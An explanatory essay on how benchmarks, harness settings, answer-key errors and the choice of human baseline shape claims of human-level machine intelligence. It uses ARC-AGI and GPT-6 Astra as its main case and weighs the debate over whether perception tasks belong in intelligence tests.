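# Benchmark choice and human baselines in claims about machine intelligence

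## How a test score becomes a claim about human-level intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) compare their systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be physics problems, photographs to label or games to win. To include people in the comparison, researchers add a human baseline, which is the score, or in a game the number of moves, of a stated group of people on the same tasks. When a system's result reaches the baseline, someone usually announces that the system has reached human level. That phrase has no fixed meaning. It means only that a machine matches some human reference, so the speaker must name the people and the tasks to make the claim specific.

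In September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The announcement included a statement by Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI. Kamradt wrote that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That claim is based on a record of moves in some small games. Getting from the record to the claim takes six steps: someone names an ability, chooses tasks to represent it, chooses people to compare with, fixes the test conditions, combines the results into a number and draws a conclusion. Each step adds an assumption that isn't visible in the final number.

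### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 as a set of puzzles that untrained people could solve and machines could not. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that versions 1 and 2 share. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically two to five. The same unstated rule turns the left grid into the right one in every pair, and the solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a toy case with three examples. Each starts with a two-by-two grid that has one coloured cell and three blank ones, and in the answer all four cells have that colour. The solver then gets a grid with a new colour in a new corner. One wrong cell in the answer fails the puzzle. Version 2 uses more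 complex rules. For example, a solver may have to crop a picture to its frame, rescale the shapes inside and fit each shape into a matching hole. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes version 3, which replaces the still puzzle with a turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few keys, an undo and sometimes a click, but no instructions, and has to find out by trying what the keys do and what counts as winning, over a series of levels that build on one another.

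### From an ability to a set of tasks

The makers of ARC-AGI name their ability with some care. Versions 1 and 2 aim at fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve new problems without much prior knowledge. Version 3 adds exploring, setting goals and planning, and its makers measure all of this by efficiency: how few moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game. A psychologist or an economist could define intelligence otherwise and would then build a different test. Such disagreement is common. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. About 78 percent of the articles defined what they meant to measure, and the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. (When two reviewers coded the same articles they agreed only moderately, so these shares are approximate.)

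The chosen tasks then have to represent the ability. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, uses word problems from school mathematics to represent reasoning in several steps. Tasks can leave out part of the ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. Examiners pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's good result on the exam does not predict how it will cope with large numbers.

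Tasks can also demand skills they aren't meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a special format, and a model that reasons correctly but breaks the format may lose the mark. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, may fail a visual puzzle because it missed the rule or because it misread the picture. The ARC-AGI grids are stored as lists of numbers. A program can give a model those numbers as text, while a person sees colours, so the puzzle is then the same for both only in a formal sense.

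### People and test conditions

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on candidate games for version 3 and did not select them for experience with puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of moves among the people who completed that level. The comparison therefore assumes that people who finish a level, in a paid session at a test centre, represent people in general. That may be reasonable, but readers need to know about it to understand the claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how they recruited participants, how many took part, what qualifications the participants had and what resources they could use. But only 32.4 percent of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline, and *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and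 Transparency*, a review of 115 baselines, found most of the comparisons untrustworthy.

The machine's test conditions matter as much. A model plays a game through software called a harness, which passes it the screen, returns its moves, and sets its memory, tools and instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, and it reached 62.7 percent at best. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, and Astra reached 99.9 percent. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent in this second harness.

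OpenAI had made the same point two months earlier about an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent once it could keep its reasoning and its history was condensed instead of cut off. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest a similar effect. Human players remember their last move without help, while a model's ability to do so depends on its settings.

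ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The higher score is therefore not necessarily the true one, and comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, to this mistake, which the outlet admits making in its own coverage.

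### Why a perfect solver can score below 100 percent

A scoring program compares each answer with an answer key. If the key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, a solver who answers every question correctly scores 95. To score higher, a system would have to reproduce some of the key's errors. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset of Tamil telephone speech, states this limit for its own labels, which it estimates are right about 97.1 percent of the time. A score much above that would mean agreement with the labellers' mistakes. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from 197 clips judged by one listener.

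Label error rates can be well above five percent. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have used to test image classifiers for more than a decade. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1 percent of its 50,000 validation images have a wrong label according to one human relabelling, and 15.7 percent according to another. The errors are concentrated among the images one would naturally study to find the limits of machine vision. Guo examined the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Among those whose labels could be clearly judged right or wrong, 61 percent were mislabelled.

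Grading also introduces errors. In one physics problem, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where the key had √6P/18. The grading program awarded zero, although the two expressions are equal. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this case when they had physicists audit six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions by subject experts, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 47.3 percent before the audit and 78.7 percent after it. The first figure covers 202 questions and the second only the 116 that remained, so the model earned about 96 questions' worth of credit before and 91 after. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from dropping questions. For this benchmark, the auditors also reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run, so faulty questions that it had been marked as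 passing stayed in. The corrected score may be somewhat too high, but the original was plainly too low as a measure of physics ability.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can carry over into later benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from two older tests, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, in newer benchmarks that had reused their questions. These errors can also affect human scores. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) measures human accuracy as agreement with the benchmark's own answer, a common method. When that answer is wrong, people who answer correctly are marked wrong, so a human baseline of 90 percent may count some correct answers among the other 10 percent.

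A benchmark's real ceiling is often below 100 percent and often unknown. This makes it harder to judge saturation, the point at which top systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling and found nearly half of 60 text benchmarks saturated. They distinguish saturation from human-level performance. Models can exceed a human baseline and still differ clearly from one another. They can also cluster at a low score, so that the benchmark no longer separates them even though none has solved the task.

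### One scale for machine and people

Raw percentages mislead in another way, because guessing earns marks. Someone who guesses at random gets about 25 percent on questions with four options and 50 percent on questions with two. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) rescales its results for this reason, since its tests offer different numbers of options and the raw rates would not be comparable. To compare a model with people, one can subtract the chance level from both:

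chance-corrected score = (model − chance) / (human − chance)

A result of 0 means no better than guessing, and 1 means equal to the human baseline. Research on Atari video games, such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), uses the same formula with random play instead of chance and calls the result a human-normalized score. A negative score means the system played worse than random.

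On a hypothetical test with four options per question, random guessing scores 25 percent on average, a model scores 70, crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks) score 60, and experts score 85.

| Compared with | Calculation | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | (70 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 45 / 35 | 1.29 |
| Experts | (70 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 45 / 60 | 0.75 |

The same answers put the model well above human level or a quarter below it, depending on which group of people it is compared with. Both figures are correct, so a headline could report either, and the reader could not tell from "human level" which group the writer meant.

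The formula is also sensitive to a weak baseline. If the crowd workers had hurried and scored 30 percent, the model would be at 9 times their level without answering any more questions correctly. On a test of 100 questions, sampling error alone gives the model's 70 percent a range of roughly 61 to 79 percent. Its level relative to experts could then be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.90, even with the experts' score held fixed. Only 16 percent of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

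Other scoring rules reflect other judgements. ARC-AGI-3 divides the human number of moves by the machine's and squares the result, so a system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 percent for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count more than early ones, and a cap limits the credit for unusually short solutions. Two very different systems could both score 63 percent. One could finish every level with about a quarter more moves than the baseline, while the other could match the baseline in 63 percent of the games and complete no levels in the rest. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games, although people have solved every game in the benchmark.

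### What the number is taken to show

Astra, in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. On that basis, ARC Prize wrote that the model had passed human parity by the benchmark's measure of efficiency. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed mechanics and definite goals. The efficiency claim requires a sound baseline and a sound count of moves. A claim about human-level intelligence would also require that the games represent that broader ability and that the testers represent people in general.

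Researchers who agree on every test score still disagree about whether the scores show human-level intelligence. They disagree about which tasks count, for example, whether failing a visual task that any child can do is evidence about a machine's intelligence or only about its vision. They also disagree about whether to compare the machine with the average adult, a trained specialist or the best person alive. They dispute the choice of benchmarks too, because a different selection can make the same machine look closer to human ability or further from it.

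## The view that tasks easy for people show what machines still lack

Many AI researchers think the best test of a machine is something that ordinary people do without effort, like picking up a new game in a few minutes or seeing which object in a picture is in front of another. An examiner learns a lot about a person from a hard exam because the examiner can assume the person has many other abilities. Someone who passes a physics exam can usually also recognise a friend and learn a card game, but a machine may have learned physics without gaining any of these other abilities. On this view, a test should check for the abilities that people share, including perception, because ordinary exams leave them out.

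### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

François Chollet, who made ARC-AGI, has developed this argument in the most detail. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses chess to show how a test of skill can mislead. In 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer scientist, listed the abilities that chess calls for: reasoning, search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a machine would need them too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, but neither the program nor what its makers had learned carried over to anything except similar board games. Chollet argues that chess involves all those abilities only in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with a general ability that could also be used to learn many other subjects. Deep Blue did not need that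 ability because its engineers programmed the skill into it.

Developers can raise a system's skill with built-in knowledge, which Chollet calls priors, or with training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that stores the right move for a huge number of situations and, in a new situation, returns the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, although it hardly generalises at all. A real example is OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. It beat top players after training on 45,000 years of play, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

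Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into skill at new tasks. The measure applies to a stated range of tasks and accounts for how much each task differs from what the system has already encountered. His formal version separates the learner from what it has learned. During training, the system works on a task and produces a "skill program", a frozen set of abilities for that task, which is then scored on new situations during evaluation. For a game-playing neural network, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is only the skill program. If two systems start with similar priors and get a similar amount of practice on tasks they didn't know in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

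Tests of learned knowledge measure a skill but can't measure how much study or training it took to acquire. A student who passes a medical exam after studying ten textbooks can get the same mark as a model that passes after training on every textbook in print.

Critics sometimes accuse AI sceptics of changing the test for intelligence after a machine passes it, for example by no longer counting checkers as thinking once a machine plays it well. Chollet replies that no single skill could ever have demonstrated intelligence in a machine. He attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to the engineers who wrote it.

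### Core knowledge and the human frame of reference

A fair comparison of learning efficiency requires the machine and the person to start from similar knowledge. Chollet takes his list of starting knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people are born with. According to the theory, people expect objects to hold together, to go on existing and to affect one another only by contact. They expect some objects to be agents that pursue goals. They can compare, add and subtract small numbers, and they grasp distance, direction and whether one thing is inside another. A test that assumes only this knowledge can't use words, arrows, cats, dogs or chess, since people have to learn about these. Chollet grants that psychologists haven't settled the exact list.

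He also has to explain why the tasks should suit people. Part of his answer is the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which any two optimisation methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. Any method, including human intelligence, can beat random guessing only if it suits the problems at hand. People quickly find a nearly optimal short route through a small set of points, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest point. They are good at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three and helpless in four. Chollet compares this with physical fitness, which lets a person run, swim and climb but doesn't make the human body suited to the surface of Venus.

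"General" intelligence is general over some range of tasks, and Chollet argues that the range relevant to people is the only one researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He offers his definition as one that researchers can act on, not as the only true one.

### When nobody can find a problem that only people can solve

Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, gave a more practical definition of AGI in *AI's Achilles Heel*, a Scientific American interview from the week in July 2025 when the foundation previewed version 3. One of the foundation's definitions, already described, is that a machine matches human learning efficiency. The other, based on observation, is that AGI has arrived only when nobody can come up with problems that people can do and AI cannot.

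This definition requires no theory of what intelligence is, and one good counterexample is enough to reject a claim of AGI. It also gives ARC Prize a programme of work. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the foundation's competition, states the design rule for every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, describes each new version as a response to limitations revealed by progress on the previous one.

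It is less clear who the "people" in the definition are. According to Kamradt, ARC Prize tested 400 people on ARC-AGI-2, and the average person scored 66 percent. Covering every question took the pooled answers of five to ten people. A machine could therefore beat the average participant and still fail a problem that another participant had solved. The definition also depends on how hard people search for counterexamples. If nobody finds one for a year, there may be none left, or the searchers may have run out of ideas.

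After the release of version 3, when top models scored below 1 percent, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, as Semafor reported. GPT-6 Astra brought a rapid improvement within six months, which is real progress by his standard.

### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists had noticed decades earlier that machines do badly at what people find easy. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that getting them to see and move about as well as a one-year-old was hard and perhaps impossible. This is Moravec's paradox. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the example that people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the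 multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved well survived and raised offspring, and people inherited their abilities. Written calculation is a recent invention, and the brain does it badly. Moravec (2000) estimates in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that the brain uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. Early computers looked powerful because people compared them with the brain at calculation, where it is weakest.

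Moravec also estimated how much computation this hidden work takes. The retina processes about a million regions of an image some ten times a second. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions to process each region each time, so imitating the retina alone takes more than a billion instructions per second. For the whole brain, he extrapolated to almost 100 trillion instructions per second, though he called the extrapolation risky. Research robots had run on about one million for decades. On this account, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes, and a benchmark made of exam questions tests only the abilities humans acquired most recently. Moravec had gone further in *Robots That Rove*, arguing that intelligence seems to follow from mobility and that mobile robots were the most likely route to common sense in machines.

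Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He says nobody has tested it. Testing it would mean rating how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for machines, then plotting one rating against the other, and the result would depend on the tasks chosen. Many tasks are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. AI researchers find neither group interesting. They concentrate on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so they see a negative relationship between the two ratings.

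Narayanan also points out that computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, neural networks running on graphics processors became much better at recognising objects, using ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book.

His criticism is a strong objection to using the paradox to predict which tasks machines will master next. It is a weaker objection to testing machines on easy tasks, which requires only some tasks that people find easy and machines can't do, not a general law. The breakthrough in vision is also largely consistent with Moravec's explanation. Moravec blamed a shortage of computing power, and in 2000 he expected the gap to close in two or three decades. Narayanan, too, thinks progress had to wait for the right processors. He speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system can learn without the older abilities underneath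 it. If that is right, there is a stronger case for including perception in a test of intelligence.

### Perception as part of abstraction

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, had already made a stronger argument of this kind. By high-level perception they meant making sense of complex data in terms of concepts, from recognising an object to grasping a whole situation. They complained that AI researchers skipped this step by writing their programs' descriptions of the data themselves. One target was BACON, a program meant to model scientific discovery. It found laws such as Kepler's in tables of figures, but people who already knew the answer had chosen which figures to supply. Another was the Structure-Mapping Engine, which finds analogies by matching two structured descriptions. Such a program can match planets circling a heavier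 sun with electrons circling a heavier nucleus, but only after a programmer has described both in those terms and left out irrelevant details such as the sun's colour and temperature.

Chalmers and his co-authors hold that a separate module could not supply the descriptions later, even in principle, because the right description depends on what the thinker is trying to do. In a small ARC-style example, a square of five by five cells is blue along the edge and black inside. A solver can describe it as 16 blue cells, as four bars or as a frame around a space. If the hidden rule is to colour whatever is enclosed, describing the square as a frame makes the rule easy to state, but nothing in the grid marks that description as the right one. The solver has to compare the examples, guess at a rule and look again, so seeing the frame and finding the rule are hard to separate.

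Other researchers on analogy disagreed. *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002), a review, lists the steps many of them considered necessary: recognise a source, given a description of the target; map one to the other; transfer information; and store the outcome. Chalmers and his colleagues wanted to add a step for building descriptions, which would run in parallel with the others. In *Analogy Just Looks like High Level Perception* (1998), Forbus, Gentner and colleagues defended studying mapping as a separate process that works the same way whatever the subject.

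The 1992 argument is convincing for puzzles in which the solver has to find the right description, but less so for tasks that require only accurate vision. A model that misreads the colour of one cell in a blurred picture has made an error of low-level perception, and the argument gives no reason to count that as a failure of abstraction. Tests such as BLINK, a set of visual questions that people can answer almost at a glance, may contain both kinds of difficulty.

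### Giving sight and hearing a share of the score

Psychologists' theories of human ability also give perception a place. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on which test results tend to go together. The list has ten abilities, and each counts for 10 percent of the total:

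- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Visual processing includes recognising objects, noticing what is odd or missing in a picture, producing images and reasoning about space. Auditory processing includes transcribing speech, keeping a beat and judging simple patterns in music. The scores below come from Hendrycks and colleagues, with those for the other eight abilities added together.

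| Model | Visual (of 10) | Auditory (of 10) | Other eight (of 80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 4 | 6 | 47 | 57 |

A system that handled only text could not score above 80 percent, and it would lose further points on tests of working memory and speed that use pictures or sound. Sight and hearing account for 10 of the 30 points that separate GPT-4 and GPT-5. Leaving out both abilities and rescaling the rest to 100 would make GPT-4 look closer to human level, raising its score from 27 to 34 percent, but would raise GPT-5's only from 57 to 59.

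Hendrycks and his co-authors weight the abilities equally to favour breadth, but the theory doesn't require equal weights or their particular list of abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad human abilities from the same tradition, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and his co-authors leave out touch and motor skill because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or actuators. But cameras and microphones are sensors too, so this reason alone doesn't explain why they include hearing but not touch. When the 2026 paper reduces the ten abilities to two cognitive dimensions, it assigns sight and hearing to neither.

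The approach also differs from Chollet's by giving nearly a third of the total score to general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which are largely learned and which Chollet would keep out of the test.

### What passing and failing can establish

Kamradt accepts that a machine could pass ARC without being generally intelligent. He told Scientific American that the puzzles teach a small skill and require the solver to repeat it, so they measure learning within a narrow domain. The issue came up in December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5 percent on version 1 and Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks whether o3 had shown intelligence or merely exposed the limits of the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that a definition tied so closely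 to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class, which is the same argument Chollet makes about chess.

Spending more per puzzle can also raise a score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that in late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6 percent of ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle. A system by the company Poetiq reached 54 percent at $30 per puzzle by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro write solutions and improve them over repeated rounds. The underlying models differ, so the extra spending may not explain the whole gain. Defenders can reply that trying, checking and revising is part of intelligence. The organisers of the 2025 competition drew a similar conclusion from its best entries.

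A more serious difficulty is that ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a model makes in a game but not the text, code and other games it trained on beforehand. Chollet's definition requires testers to account for that experience, and in his 2019 paper he advises against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than people have. ARC's defenders answer that the games are new, so earlier training helps only if the model can generalise from it. They can add that adult testers have played games before too. This reply is fair if the hidden games differ from anything in the training data, but outsiders usually can't check that.

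One can take these tests seriously without accepting that they define intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence is only efficient learning. But it accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence, which is enough to make a high ARC score relevant evidence.

Failure on these tasks is also hard to interpret. A blind mathematician would fail puzzles shown only on a screen, but that wouldn't show that she can't reason. Chollet himself says that a system without human priors starts at a disadvantage, so its low score may reflect missing knowledge rather than slow learning. People also fail tasks that are trivial for a machine, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, and are still considered generally intelligent.

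Defenders of the view can concede most of this. Chollet's claim is about human-like intelligence, so a gap on human tasks matters even if the machine excels at others. The blind mathematician could solve the puzzle if someone described it to her or let her feel the grid. Testers can similarly give a model the grid as text. If it still fails, image processing is not the cause, though the model may have trouble recovering a two-dimensional shape from a list of numbers.

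## The view that perception tasks are not evidence of intelligence

People who would leave perception out of intelligence tests altogether use the blind mathematician as their central example. She can't recognise a face or read a clock on the wall, and nobody thinks her less intelligent for it. She lacks one channel for receiving information but can still reason about it. A perception task is one that people solve by recognising what is in front of them, without deliberate steps of inference. On this view, a machine that fails such a task may only have a poor input channel, and evidence of intelligence has to come from tasks that require working out something the input doesn't state.

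Similarly, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that before a person takes a written test, an expert should examine them and make sure the test is appropriate, because the test can miss a problem as simple as poor eyesight. *Vision language models are blind*, a paper from July 2024, tested four models on seven tasks, mostly simple geometry such as counting things or spotting intersecting shapes. The results were so poor that the paper likened the models, at worst, to an intelligent blind person making educated guesses. Willison (2024) linked to the paper on his blog but disliked this framing. But if the comparison is right, the failures are evidence about the models' eyesight and only weak evidence about their intelligence.

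The comparison with blind people is limited because they still perceive a great deal through their other senses. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues describe how touch can make up for missing sight in the concepts blind people form. Blindness shows that a mind can do without sight, but leaves open whether it could do without all the senses.

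### Turing's typed questions

In the test Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and has to say which is which. The interrogator can't see, touch or hear them. Turing thought this was an advantage because it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". His sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move.

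Turing also applied the principle to both machines and people. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Strictly speaking, he excluded only how the contestants look and sound, but his format also rules out testing their sight, since the interrogator can't show them a picture.

Turing addressed eyesight more directly when he discussed teaching a machine as one teaches a child. He thought a machine's lack of legs or eyes was no cause for worry, since Helen Keller was educated despite being deaf and blind. In his view, teaching required only some means of two-way communication. He also guessed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions and only a very small fraction for higher thinking. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than a billion binary digits of storage to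 play the imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man". Turing concluded from this imbalance between vision and thinking that a thinking machine could be fairly small, whereas Moravec later used it to argue for the importance of perception.

Turing did not oppose machine vision. At the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", he recommends trying two ways to begin building intelligent machines. One is to start with an abstract activity such as chess, and the other is to give a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English by pointing at things.

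Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the machine from the person after five minutes. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a 2025 experiment in which people talked for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. The result did not end the argument about machine intelligence, partly because leading models still made mistakes that few people would make, such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". That mistake may come from the form of the input, since language models usually receive text in chunks of several letters.

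### A definition that names no sense organ

Turing offered a test and declined to define thinking. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. The environment sends it an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into a formula:

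Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent, described by how it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | an environment, described by the probability of each observation and reward it may send next |
| E | all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(μ, π) | the total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
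| K(μ) | the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| Υ(π) | the agent's universal intelligence |

The measure multiplies the reward an agent can expect in each environment by a weight that is larger for simpler environments, then adds up the results. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 6 bits has a weight of 1/64. This weighting reflects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Deep Blue would score very low because it earns reward at chess and almost nowhere else. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, since no program can find K, the length of the shortest description, for every environment. The ranking of two agents can also change with the programming language used to measure length.

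Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence treats an observation the same way whether it is the word "cold" or a million pixel values, so an agent does not score lower merely because it has no eyes. They wonder whether people would score very well, since much of the human brain is set up to process signals from human sense organs, which they regard as a specialisation.

But the definition doesn't exclude perception either. Some environments in E reward an agent only if it finds the structure in a stream of pixels, and an agent that can't do this earns less, by an amount that depends on the weights of those environments. A program that describes a realistic street scene is presumably long, so such scenes would count for little. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the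 appeal to Occam's razor. Without that weighting, the formula gives no reason to count realistic scenes for so little.

The formula also does not specify where the agent ends and its environment begins. A vision-language model has a component that converts a picture into numbers for the rest of the model. If that component is part of the environment, the agent receives a blurred observation and should be judged on how it uses that observation, but if the component is part of the agent, the blur is the agent's failure. People who excuse a machine's poor perception treat the component as part of the environment, which Legg and Hutter's definition neither supports nor rules out.

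### What a system knows and what it can show

Psychologists face the same problem when they study infants and animals, who can't take an ordinary test. They distinguish competence, the knowledge a creature has, from performance, what it does when asked to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. A native speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim".

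Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make the same distinction for machines. One of his examples is a baby who drops a favourite toy, as if unaware that it will fall. The baby may know about falling but have poor control of its hands. Psychologists therefore tested infants without requiring them to use their hands, by showing them a puppet show in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The infants looked longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, so Firestone concludes that they had known about gravity all along.

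He gives a similar case from machine vision. Some image classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". They have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer that the picture shows nothing in particular. When Zhou and Firestone showed people the pattern with a short list of such labels, the participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Much of the apparent difference between people and machines came from the answers each was allowed to give. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* cites related work in which extra task demands hid what language models could do.

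The distinction can help excuse failures of sight, but anyone who uses it this way has to remove the suspected obstacle and test again, and sometimes the failure remains. Researchers once raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language, in case chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone's example for machines is an experiment in which Kim and colleagues trained nine neural networks on puzzles made of simple shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Firestone could not attribute this to poor acuity or to the choice of labels, and concluded that the difference between humans and machines was probably deep.

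Kim and colleagues attributed the failures to the networks being feedforward, meaning that signals travel through them in one direction only. That conclusion needs some caution, because the failure of nine particular networks is weak evidence about what every feedforward network can learn. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) examined visual reasoning tasks and found that feedback might not be necessary for them.

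Firestone asks whether machines process information as people do, which he says is separate from whether they are truly intelligent. His argument therefore supports the claim that a wrong answer on a visual test may have a cause unrelated to what the test is meant to measure, but not the broader claim that perception is irrelevant to intelligence.

### The same rule for successes

If failing to read a clock face is not evidence against a machine's intelligence, then outperforming people at recognising faces or spotting tumours is not evidence for it, because these are all perception tasks. Suppose a machine has chance-corrected scores of 0.6 on reasoning, 1.2 on recognising faces and 0.3 on reading clocks. Someone who counts the success on faces but drops the failure on clocks will overestimate the machine.

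| Tasks counted | Average |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, faces and clocks | 0.70 |
| Reasoning and faces | 0.90 |
| Reasoning only | 0.60 |

Excluding only the clock task brings the machine close to human level, but excluding both perception tasks leaves it further from human level than counting every task. Excluding all perception tasks can instead help a machine whose perception is worse than its reasoning, so applying the rule consistently doesn't favour optimists or sceptics in general.

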